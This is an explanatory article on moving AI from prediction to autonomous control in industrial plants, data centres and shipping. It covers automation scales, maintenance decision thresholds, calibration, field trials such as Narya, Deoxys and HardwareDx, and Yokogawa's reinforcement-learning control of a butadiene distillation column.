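# From prediction to autonomous decisions: AI in energy, shipping and infrastructure

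## How industrial plants are run, and what it means to give AI a decision

Autonomous industrial control is the use of artificial intelligence to choose and carry out actions on physical equipment, such as opening a valve, increasing a generator's output or turning a ship, without a person approving each one. For years, AI in heavy industry was used more narrowly, to predict when a pump would fail or how much electricity a city would use the next day, and engineers, dispatchers and crews decided how to respond. The two uses can share the same sensors and even the same model, but in autonomous control the model's output goes to the system that controls the equipment rather than to a person.

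Engineers call that system operational technology (OT), meaning the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the computers that handle payroll and email. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards agency NIST applies the term to factories, pipelines, power grids and railways, and also to the ventilation and door locks of an office building.

### The layers of a plant

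In a plant that cleans raw natural gas and compresses it for a pipeline, for example, the bottom level consists of sensors and actuators. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and vibration, and actuators are the valves, motors and breakers that change the process. A controller connects the two. It compares each measurement with a target value, called the set point, and sends the actuator a correction, then repeats the cycle with a new measurement.

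The usual rule for the correction is decades old and fits on one line:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Suppose the gas leaving a cooler should be at 40 °C and the sensor reads 43. The error e is three degrees, and u is how far to open the cooling-water valve. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the error. The second opens it further the longer the error lasts, and the third adjusts it according to how fast the error is growing or shrinking. An engineer picks the three constants when the loop goes into service, and they stay fixed until somebody retunes the loop.

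Supervisory control sits above the basic loops. Its software calculates their set points, perhaps 38 °C at the cooler and 92% speed at the compressor, based on the day's gas and the price of power. NIST describes such loops as nested, with one loop supplying the set point of another. An AI system at this level changes only the set points, and the basic loops still move the valves.

Operators in the control room watch all this on screens, respond to alarms and change set points, and they can switch a loop to manual. At a higher level, maintenance engineers and planners decide which machines to take out of service and what the plant will produce.

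| Layer | What it settles in the gas plant | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | The reading itself, the movement of the valve | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Basic feedback loops | How far to open the valve to hold 40 °C | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Supervisory optimisation | Whether 40 °C is the right target | Seconds to minutes, sometimes hours |
| Control room | What to do about an alarm, when to change mode | Minutes to hours |
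| Maintenance and planning | When to stop the compressor for cleaning or overhaul | Days to months |

NIST gives a single range of milliseconds to minutes for the cycle times of basic and supervisory loops, and says that owners must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Finer divisions of these timescales are rules of thumb and vary from plant to plant. A system spread over a wide area has the same layers, but they communicate over longer distances. The control centre of a pipeline or a railway may poll its remote sites every five seconds or every sixty, while equipment at each site runs the local process.

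Speed explains much of how plants divide work between people and machines. NIST observes that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes reliably, so those processes need automatic controllers. In the same guide, NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. Plants have met both demands by having people choose the set points and machines hold them. AI that acts at the supervisory level or in the control room is therefore moving into work that people have done and were fast enough to do.

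### One hot compressor, handled three ways

The compressor in the gas plant squeezes the gas in two stages, with a water cooler in between. Scale has built up inside the cooler, so the gas reaches the second stage warmer than it should and leaves it at, say, 135 °C instead of the normal 120 °C. At 150 °C, a separate safety system will stop the compressor.

A predictive AI model compares the temperature with past records for the same load and estimates a 30% chance of a forced stop within ten days. The estimate goes to a maintenance engineer, and the model changes nothing in the plant. The engineer may book a cleaning, ask for a lower load or dismiss the estimate as another false alarm.

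In advisory mode the software also recommends an action, such as cutting the speed by 4% and shifting the load to the standby machine until a crew can clean the cooler on Thursday. An operator carries out the recommendation or declines it. The operator may have a good reason to decline, such as knowing that the standby machine has a leaking seal that nobody has recorded.

In closed loop the software writes the new speed set point itself. A minute later it reads the temperature again, and if the gas is still too hot it cuts the speed further. The AI's output goes straight to the equipment, and the measured result feeds its next decision. (The plant's basic loops are closed in all three cases. The term here describes what happens to the AI's output.)

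If instead the cooler is clean but a faulty temperature sensor reads 15 degrees high, the predictive system prompts an unnecessary inspection. In advisory mode, the operator can check a second gauge. The closed-loop controller slows a healthy compressor, and when the faulty reading doesn't improve, slows it again. Its designers have to anticipate sensor faults because no one checks the reading before the controller acts.

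The boundaries between levels of automation are less clear in practice than on paper. When an operator accepts every recommendation without checking it, an advisory system works much like a closed loop.

Plants and regulators can also limit closed-loop operation to an operational envelope, the set of conditions in which a system has approval to act on its own. The compressor's envelope might require a speed between 70% and 100%, gas of the usual composition and two temperature sensors that agree. The term is prominent in shipping, where Lloyd's Register, a body that assesses the safety of ships, separates it from the narrower "operational design domain". The design domain covers the environmental, geographical and operational conditions for safe running. The envelope adds the system's configuration, its changes from one state to another, and the division of tasks between people and automation.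 These additions matter on land too, where a controller approved for use with two operators on shift is not automatically approved for a night with one.

### Fixed rules, learned behaviour and plans made on the spot

Some equipment has long been able to act without human approval. In one of NIST's examples, a railway control system stops a train before it enters a section of track that is flooded or occupied by another train. Protective devices on electricity networks can act on local programming without instructions from the control centre. Small programmable controllers run assembly lines with minimal human involvement.

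In all of these, an engineer wrote down the condition and the response beforehand, for example that the train must stop if the track section is occupied. Other people can read that rule, argue with it and test it on either side of its threshold.

The AI discussed here works differently, in one of two ways. Some systems learn their behaviour, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator first. The controller's response to a hot compressor then depends on a large set of fitted numbers, with no explicit rule such as "if the gas is too hot, slow down". Other systems plan at run time. Model predictive control uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead within limits, applies the first step and plans again. An agent built on a large language model can also put together a sequence of actions for a situation its developers never listed.

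Conventional control and AI overlap. In many predictive controllers, engineers write the model and the limits, so an inspector can read both even without knowing every move in advance. Many plant engineers would call such a controller ordinary advanced control rather than AI. Fixed rules can also behave badly. If the three constants in a basic control loop are poorly chosen, the valve can swing back and forth all day. Learned or planned behaviour has to be checked differently, because reading the rule is no longer enough. Testing has to cover the situations the system might face, and there are far more of those than there are rules.

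### Scales of automation

Attempts to measure how much a machine decides go back to the sea floor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully independent robots were out of reach at the time, but a computer could handle short stretches of work under restricted conditions while a person watched and stepped in. Their ladder of ten levels, in its usual later summary, runs from no help to no say:

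1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
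10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The advisory compressor system sits at level 4, or at level 5 if the operator only has to press "accept". Closed-loop operation begins around level 6, although a thirty-second veto is useful only if the operator can understand the problem in that time. The predictive system doesn't fit the scale well, because it recommends nothing, which suggests level 1, but analyses more data than a large team could.

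Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high. They meant the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Applied to the gas plant, with a plain overheat switch for comparison, it gives this:

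| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive monitor | Automatic | Automatic | Person | Person |
| Advisory system | Automatic | Automatic | Software proposes, person chooses | Person |
| Closed-loop controller | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Overheat switch | Automatic | One comparison with a limit | Engineer, years earlier | Automatic |

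The predictive monitor does all its analysis automatically but leaves every action to people. Averaging the columns would make it "half automated", which describes neither its analysis nor its action. The overheat switch does almost no analysis, yet it has full authority to stop the machine. A buyer who hears that a product is "highly automated" therefore learns very little about whether it can control equipment.

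An operator can have a controller that does far more than the old one, still keep the stop button and a veto over large changes, and gain a better view of the process. A single ladder of automation levels is also misleading here, because it implies that the person loses some control with each gain in automation.

The table's four columns describe only who is supposed to do what. In a reply to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match real operations. The table can show that an operator must approve each speed change, but not whether the operator will notice a bad one.

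The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used its own scale of four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its rules. A degree-one ship has crew aboard, some automated processes and decision support. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship while crew remain aboard. At degree three, the ship is still controlled remotely but has no crew aboard. At degree four, the ship's own system decides and acts. The scale combines where people are with how much authority the software has. Moving from degree two to degree three removes the crew but need not change what the software decides. A person ashore may choose every turn of a degree-three ship, while a degree-one ship holds its course automatically for long stretches.

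The IMO's new code for autonomous cargo ships, adopted in May 2026 and voluntary for now, covers all four degrees of autonomy, according to the trade publication gCaptain. *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the Norwegian ship-classification company DNV, reports that the code applies to individual autonomous or remote functions even when crew aboard perform others. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, likewise expects autonomy to arrive function by function. Shipping Australia, an industry body, says the useful questions are now practical: which functions are automated or remotely controlled, where the master is, and how crew, shore staff and software divide the tasks. Plant managers could ask nearly the same questions about equipment such as a compressor.

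### Why a plant is harder to hand over than an office

Failures in office software can be expensive, but failures in a plant can also burn, poison or crush people. Information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. In operational technology (OT), according to NIST, safety comes first, followed by availability, with confidentiality last. The physical danger is also why many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when it reaches a fixed limit, whatever the main controller is doing.

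The age of the equipment is the next obstacle. NIST gives office computing components a life of three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some systems lasting more than 20. Compressors and pipes can outlast several generations of the electronics that control them. Old controllers may have no memory to spare for new software, run operating systems that no vendor still supports, and come under service contracts that lapse if the owner installs another company's product without approval. An AI system usually has to work within these limits, since few owners will replace a working control system to accommodate it. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), based on a *POWER* magazine interview with Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, summarises the argument as one about trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. Siemens Energy sells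 control systems for power plants, so it has reasons to frame the issue this way, but the limits of old equipment are real.

Many plants also run day and night. Restarting a controller may stop production, so NIST calls for exhaustive testing before deployment and for software changes to be rolled out through a system in increments. Developers therefore can't rely on releasing a model one day and patching it the next, and some updates require the owner to revalidate the system.

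Some actions also cannot be undone, such as venting gas to the air or contaminating a batch of product. Even a shutdown, the cautious choice in most emergencies, can take a plant hours or days to reverse if it was ordered by mistake. A speed set point lowered by mistake can be raised again in a few minutes with little lost output, so adjustments of that kind are an easier first decision to give to software.

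## From a forecast to a command

Suppose a model estimates that the compressor in the gas plant has a 12% chance of failing within ten days. An engineer who reads that estimate can judge from experience which repairs are possible, what they cost, whether a crew is free and whether the estimate is believable. Software that acts on the estimate needs all of this specified before it can send a command.

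### What the software needs besides a prediction

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that Microsoft runs in the data centres of its cloud service, Azure. Each physical server hosts several virtual machines, the software computers that customers rent, and when a server fails, they all go down. Narya predicts which servers will fail within seven days and decides what to do about each one without asking a person.

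Narya's designers first had to list the possible actions. Narya can steer new virtual machines away from a suspect server or block them from it altogether. It can move running ones to a healthy server with barely a pause, which engineers call live migration. It can also reboot the server's operating system, shut the server down for diagnosis, or do nothing. For the compressor, the list might be to run on, slow down, switch to the standby machine or stop for repair. The software will never take an action that isn't on the list, even one that would be obvious to an operator.

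The system then needs a measure of the harm each action would do. Narya counts interruptions to virtual machines, both on the suspect server and on the servers that receive its load. Microsoft chose interruptions over total downtime partly because customers had said frequent short breaks could annoy them more than a single long one. With a different measure, the same predictions could lead to different commands.

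Some considerations can't be expressed as a cost, so engineers write them as constraints. Blocking a server uses spare capacity, so Narya limits how many servers in a cluster it can block at once under the same prediction rule. Engineers also prohibit certain actions for certain kinds of failure. A gas plant might prohibit stopping a compressor while the standby machine is disassembled.

The next step is a decision rule. Narya's is unusual because it involves experiments. The simpler version assigns suspect servers to different actions at random and counts the interruptions that follow. The more advanced version chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it will cause the fewest interruptions. Few plant managers would experiment on compressors this way, and a fixed rule that compares expected costs is easier to defend.

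The software also needs permission to execute commands. In Narya, this means access to the services that migrate and reboot machines, with rate limits to prevent too many commands at once. In the gas plant, it would mean write access to the speed set point.

The last step is to check whether the action worked. Narya tracks each server for 10 to 30 days, counting from the decision rather than the action. Otherwise, failures that happened while waiting for a slow action would not count, and it would look better than a fast one. For the compressor, a temperature reading a minute later shows whether slowing down helped, but checking a repair takes weeks of running.

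### When to stop the compressor

Say that stopping the compressor for repair costs $40,000 and a failure in service costs $400,000. If the repair removes the risk entirely, the rule for a failure probability p is:

stop when p × 400,000 > 40,000, that is, when p > 0.1

At a forecast probability of 0.12, the expected loss from running on is $48,000. Stopping costs $40,000, so the software stops the machine. But if the true probability is 0.04, the expected loss is only $16,000, and stopping leaves the plant $24,000 worse off on average, even though the software followed its rule correctly.

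Thresholds in maintenance can be much lower than 0.1. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses representative costs of $25,000 for a missed failure and $500 for a false alarm on computer-controlled machine tools. If a justified early repair also costs about $500, the software should order a repair once the probability of failure reaches 0.02. The usual accuracy scores don't account for this 50-to-1 ratio, so a model that scores well can still be a poor basis for commands.

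The rule needs a calibrated model. A model is calibrated if, among all the machines to which it gives a 12% chance of failure, about 12% do fail. A model can put machines in the right order of risk without being calibrated. The following model ranks four compressors perfectly but gives each one three times its true probability of failure.

| Compressor | True probability | Model's estimate | Expected loss if it runs on | Automatic rule |
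|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.45 | $60,000 | Stop |
| B | 0.06 | 0.18 | $24,000 | Stop |
| C | 0.04 | 0.12 | $16,000 | Stop |
| D | 0.01 | 0.03 | $4,000 | Run |

A planner with one free crew sends it to compressor A, spending $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $60,000. The automatic rule stops A, B and C, spending $120,000 to avoid $100,000. The same model therefore gains the plant $20,000 as an adviser and loses it $20,000 as an actor. (A planner with three free crews and complete faith in the numbers would lose the same amount, so calibration matters to advisers too. But somebody who only has to decide where the crew goes next can manage with the order.)

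Engineers can check calibration by grouping past forecasts by probability and counting the failures in each group. If 4 machines fail out of 100 that the model put at 12%, they can correct the estimate to 4% without retraining the model. A plant with a handful of compressors may wait years to collect 100 cases. Training can also cause miscalibration. Failures are rare, so developers often show a model extra copies of them, which tends to raise its probabilities while leaving its ranking of machines by risk much the same.

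### Predicting a failure is different from knowing what a repair does

The rule above assumed that repair removes the whole risk. If repair only lowers the probability of failure from p to q, stopping is worthwhile when (p − q) × 400,000 > 40,000. A repair that halves the risk therefore raises the threshold for p from 0.1 to 0.2. If the repair doesn't address the cause of the problem, no value of p is high enough to justify stopping. An ordinary failure model estimates p but contains no information about q.

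Microsoft's engineers ran into this with a disk-controller error called E11. About 85% of the servers in their analysis that logged the error failed within seven days, so they expected that blocking new work and migrating the virtual machines would easily beat doing nothing. At first it made no significant difference, because many servers failed too quickly for migration to succeed or had disks that were already too damaged. After some months of testing, Levy and colleagues found that it reduced interruptions for that error by about 28%, mostly because the block kept new work off servers that went on failing. They then tested a soft reboot, which had looked promising offline, but it failed on all 51 servers where they tried it.

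Maintenance records are a poor guide to what repairs achieve because people chose which machines to repair. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) treats this effect of past maintenance policy on the data as selection bias. If engineers overhaul the compressors that worry them most, those machines may still fail more often than the others, and a model fitted to the raw records could wrongly indicate that overhauls cause failures.

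*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the bias in another Microsoft system, which chooses between rebooting an unresponsive server and moving its virtual machines elsewhere. One model predicts the downtime from the diagnostic signals, and a second predicts which action the old rules would have produced. Subtracting each prediction from what actually happened leaves the part of the downtime and the part of the choice that the signals don't explain. A third model uses these remainders to estimate the effect of the action. The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. In the gas plant, this condition would fail if an operator avoided the standby machine because of a leaking seal that wasn't in the records.

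Other data contain no actions. A standard NASA benchmark for engine failure records turbofan engines running without maintenance until they fail. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses it to test rules for scheduling overhauls, but has to assume the effect of an overhaul because the data include none. Good results on such a benchmark can't show that a real overhaul would have the assumed effect.

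A model may also overestimate the chance that an action will succeed when it has seldom been tried in a given situation. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *HardwareDx*, which describes a Google system that diagnoses failed AI servers and prescribes repairs for technicians to carry out. One of the system's two methods for choosing a repair therefore considers only those that have been tried often enough in similar cases.

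### What changes when nobody filters the output

An engineer who receives ten alarming forecasts in one morning will probably suspect the data, but software that doesn't check for an unusual number of alarms will order ten stops. If a model gives 100 compressors a failure probability of 0.12 when the true probability is 0.04, the threshold rule stops them all. This wastes $2.4 million on average, and the fleet may have no spare machines to carry the load. Operators tend to accept recommendations, so they may miss such errors, but the time they take gives somebody a chance to notice the pattern.

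In mid-2020, a firmware update caused one of Narya's prediction rules to flag far more servers, including many that were unlikely to fail soon. A separate anomaly detector caught the surge. Narya's estimated savings jumped that month, mainly because they were measured against the fixed plan it had replaced, which would have reacted badly to the false alarms.

The firmware update is an example of drift, a model's loss of accuracy as equipment or conditions change from those it was trained on. In another example from Levy and colleagues, a drop in a processor's frequency could signal imminent failure until new software began lowering the frequency to save energy. A rule that treated the drop as a warning would then act on healthy servers. The best action can also change. From January 2020, doing nothing looked slightly better than migration for one type of input/output timeout, but in late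 March migration became consistently better. Narya switched to migration, though its engineers never established what had changed.

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but a system that acts on its predictions also changes that data. If the software always orders early repairs to a compressor, nobody learns whether it would have failed. If every early repair is recorded as a correct prediction, the next model is trained to treat false alarms as real failures. Recording every repaired machine as healthy would also be wrong, because some might have failed without the repair.

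Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, studied the problem with server data from Azure and disk data from Alibaba and Backblaze. They divided each dataset into five periods and retrained the model at the start of each one. On the Azure data, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, fell from 78% in the second period to 57% in the fifth. It fell by about 14 points on Alibaba's data and 8 on Backblaze's. Because each new model had learned from the latest data, Li and colleagues attributed the loss after retraining to the treated machines, though ordinary drift may account for part of it. Their remedy counts each treated machine as partly failed and partly healthy during training, and it improved the score by 4% to 5% over the best alternative.

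Another remedy is to leave some suspect machines alone. Narya can reserve a small share of cases, typically 5% or 10%, for actions that currently look worse, which may include doing nothing. That is tolerable when the harm is a few interrupted virtual machines, but much harder to justify when a failure costs $400,000 or could injure someone. A plant can recover some of the missing evidence by having crews record how worn each part was when they removed it, although a worn bearing doesn't show when it would have failed.

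Factories' failure records had gaps before any software acted on forecasts. In *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) note that working fleets mostly lack complete histories up to failure because crews repair machines before they fail. They trained their model to predict whether a confirmed fault would occur within 7, 14 or 30 days, rather than how long a machine would last.

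### The case for closing the loop

Some operators have given AI direct control despite these problems, as Google did with its data-centre cooling, where the AI had previously only made recommendations. One reason is to avoid delay. In a case from Azure, the predictor gave a server with 16 virtual machines a 70% chance of failing, but no preventive action followed. The server accepted another virtual machine and crashed 31 hours after the prediction, taking all 17 offline. Recreating them elsewhere took well over an hour. An automatic migration might have moved most of them in time, though the E11 trial shows that migration can also fail.

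Recommendations also go unused. The US Defense Department issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the armed services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. All of the Army's Apache and Black Hawk helicopters carried the technology, yet GAO found that the Army did not regularly use it on any aircraft to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) lists weak support among maintenance crews as one reason. Automation would solve only part of this problem, because replacing a gearbox still requires a spare and a mechanic.

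There can also be more decisions than staff can handle. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) argue that grid planning now involves a mix of consumer and industrial choices too large for people to process. But they think actions with serious consequences, such as automatic grid protection, may need fallbacks and conditions for manual control, while customer energy reports can be more automated.

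A system can make that division case by case. When Deoxys estimates almost no difference between its two actions and the estimate is very uncertain, it falls back on Microsoft's older rules. This happened in about 2.3% of requests. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues found that the fallback cut the interruption rate by 18.1% with similar downtime. If a server becomes unresponsive more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys moves its virtual machines whatever the model recommends and refers the server to a person.

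### What trials have measured

The best evidence comes from trials that assigned machines at random to the new system or an older one.

| Study | Comparison | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Narya's choices against the previous fixed plan | Nine experiments, results for March 2020 | 26% fewer interruptions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Deoxys against the previous rules | 802 and 845 events, February to June 2023 | 53% less average downtime, 49.5% lower interruption rate |
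| Wen and colleagues | HardwareDx against engineers' rules | 225 repair periods on GPU machines, 2,567 on TPU machines | Repair time down 18.3% and 16.1% |

Narya's 26% saving is an estimate, projected from the tested servers to the whole fleet. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have saved about 35%, so the system achieved most of the possible saving. It did so even though about one in five of its predictor's alarms was false and the predictor missed about half of the failures it was meant to catch. These errors were tolerable because the actions caused little disruption and could be reversed.

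The HardwareDx result is less certain for GPUs, the processors used for most AI work, than for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The standard error for GPUs is 7.6 points, so the plausible range is about 3% to 33%, compared with roughly 11% to 21% for TPUs. HardwareDx also starts work only after a machine has failed, so its trial is evidence about choosing repairs, not about forecasting.

All three trials compared new software with older automatic rules, so none measured the gain from replacing a person's decision. They also took place in data centres, where a company can randomise large numbers of similar machines and most mistakes interrupt service for minutes. A refinery with six large compressors can't run such a trial, and its mistakes are more expensive.

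Microsoft has run a successor to Narya since 2024 that also sends servers for repair. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, credit it with over 36% fewer reboots. They describe no comparison group, so the figure can't be compared directly with the trial results.

Evidence from factories and vehicle fleets is thinner. Poland and colleagues worked with 72 machines in nine factories and tested their model on 15 that were left out of its training. At 30 days, 82% of its fault warnings were correct and it caught 80% of the faults. These figures measure the accuracy of the forecasts, not what the factories gained by acting on them. All nine factories belong to one company and run the same kind of machine, and the researchers do not claim that the model would work at a new site or on other equipment. In 2022, the US armed services had examples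 of apparent success but generally no metrics for judging results. By January 2026, the Navy had adopted some metrics for its ships and aircraft, but GAO still listed its recommendations on metrics to the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps as open.

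## Learning controllers in chemical plants, gas plants and cooling systems

Stopping a compressor for repair is a single decision, but running a distillation column or a large cooling plant takes a new one every few minutes, and each changes the conditions for the next. Closing a steam valve saves energy now but may leave the column short of heat in an hour, so the controller has to weigh later effects against immediate ones. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by planning with a model of the process. Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of the computation beforehand, by training a rule for choosing actions.

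### Planning with a model

At every step, an MPC controller solves a problem of this form:

minimise cost(x₀, u₀) + cost(x₁, u₁) + cost(x₂, u₂) + …

subject to x₁ = f(x₀, u₀, d₀), x₂ = f(x₁, u₁, d₁) and so on, with every x and u inside its limits

Here x is the state of the process, such as its temperatures and levels, u is the control move, and d represents disturbances the controller can forecast, such as the weather. The first line is the objective and the second gives the constraints. The function f is the model, which predicts each state from the one before. The controller applies only the first move, u₀, before planning again.

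Suppose the gas leaves the hot compressor at 135 °C and the controller must keep it below 140 °C. The afternoon heat will add 3 °C an hour, so the model predicts 138, 141 and 144 °C over the next three hours if nothing changes. It also predicts that each 1% cut in speed lowers the temperature by 1.5 °C an hour later. Lower speed reduces output, so the plan that loses the least output is to leave the speed alone for an hour, cut it by 0.7%, and cut it by a further 2% an hour later. A basic feedback loop can't plan ahead because it responds only to errors it has already measured.

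The plan depends on an accurate model. If scale in the cooler has halved the effect of a speed cut, the temperature reaches about 140.5 °C in the second hour, and the controller detects the problem only from that reading.

Good models are expensive to build and maintain. For chemical processes, they are often missing, inexact or too difficult to use in an optimisation, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Skilled staff are scarce too. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation for the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a mining company with more than 30 sites and about 3,000 basic controllers. It had only 100 advanced controllers, including MPC, and too few experienced control engineers. Computing time can also be a limit, because a problem with many uncertain outcomes may become too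 large to solve before the next move is due.

### Learning by trial and reward

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines RL in control terms, as learning to select inputs from measurements so as to minimise cumulative cost. The state is what the controller measures and the action is what it changes. The reward is a score for the result, such as the energy used with a minus sign in front. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

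G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods estimate Q, the return to expect after a given action in a given state, and correct it after each trial:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Suppose the old estimate for opening a valve is 10. A trial gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 12. With γ at 0.9, the value based on this trial is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.28. After enough trials, the policy can choose the action with the highest Q.

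RL needs no equations for the process, but it needs many trials, and a plant can't let an untrained policy experiment on a live column. Developers therefore train the policy on a simulator or on past records. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) points out that, once trained, the policy needs very little computing, whereas MPC has to solve a new optimization problem at each step.

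The reward is a common point of failure. A controller rewarded only for saving steam would learn to shut the steam off. Engineers can add a penalty for letting the level fall, but a penalty discourages violations without preventing them, and RL has trouble with processes that have several hard limits. The simulator is another weak point, since a policy may exploit errors in how it models the real plant.

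*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between RL and MPC as blurry, because some RL controllers learn a model and plan with it, and some MPC controllers update their models from data. Other controllers combine the two deliberately. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), for example, adds a learned estimate of long-run value to a predictive controller and tests it against plain MPC on a simulated reactor.

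### How FKDPP limits each change

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan developed factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), the RL method with the longest record in a chemical plant. The original paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), applied it to a simulated factory for vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The simulated process is demanding. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which used a model of the same kind of plant, lists eight sections, recycling of unused ingredients and 36 malfunctions, from a failed pump to heavy rain.

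"Dynamic policy programming" is the part that limits each change. An ordinary learner switches to whichever action looks best after the latest trials, even if it looks best only by chance. The next trials may send it back again. Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, a later method from the Nara group, call this policy oscillation and warn that a worse policy in the middle of training could do physical damage. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In its simplest form, it leads to this update:

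new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(Q/σ)

A larger σ makes the policy change more slowly. Suppose the old policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability, and the latest estimates value opening it one unit higher than closing it. Without the penalty, the learner would always open the valve. With σ at 1, it opens the valve 73% of the time, and with σ at 5, only 55%. If the next batch of trials favours closing it, the errors in the two batches partly cancel. The penalty doesn't guarantee that every new policy is better than the last, so the 2021 method also mixes each new policy with the old one.

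The "factorial" part splits the problem among the control variables. Ten valves with five settings each have almost ten million joint settings, but a learner that treats each valve separately has only 50 settings to consider. This makes it harder to coordinate valves that need to move together. The "kernel" part estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from its similarity to states already sampled, which reduces the number of trials. The Nara group had earlier used a kernel version without the factorial part to teach a robotic hand to unscrew a bottle cap.

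Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator. It learned a stable policy without being given a model, raised output, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. So even in the developers' own simulation, its advantage over the model-based controller was that it avoided the modelling work. But in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues acknowledge that much of the time spent setting up RL goes on trial and error with its settings, and they propose a more cautious version that tolerates poor settings.

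### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, which is hard to separate because the other hydrocarbons in the mixture boil at similar temperatures. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Chai, the plant had already tried MPC and rule-based automation on this column without success.

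The project began in August 2020. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa describes how engineers built a simulator from plant data and FKDPP produced a control model in about 30 learning trials. The engineers checked the model against historical and live data, and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

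For the next six months, the AI only proposed valve settings, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, typed into the control system. After that, the AI controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

The first direct test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The AI controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. This exceeded the 30-day target, but the run was too short to rule out failures that happen once in several years. Hasegawa reports that production over the period was average for normal operation, so the test didn't show higher output.

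In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff also say that a person can't operate both valves at once, and that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, which they would like to narrow to 2%.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year, through a temperature range of about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. In its announcement, Yokogawa (2023) claimed a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the claim covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the column's total steam use would fall by 10%.

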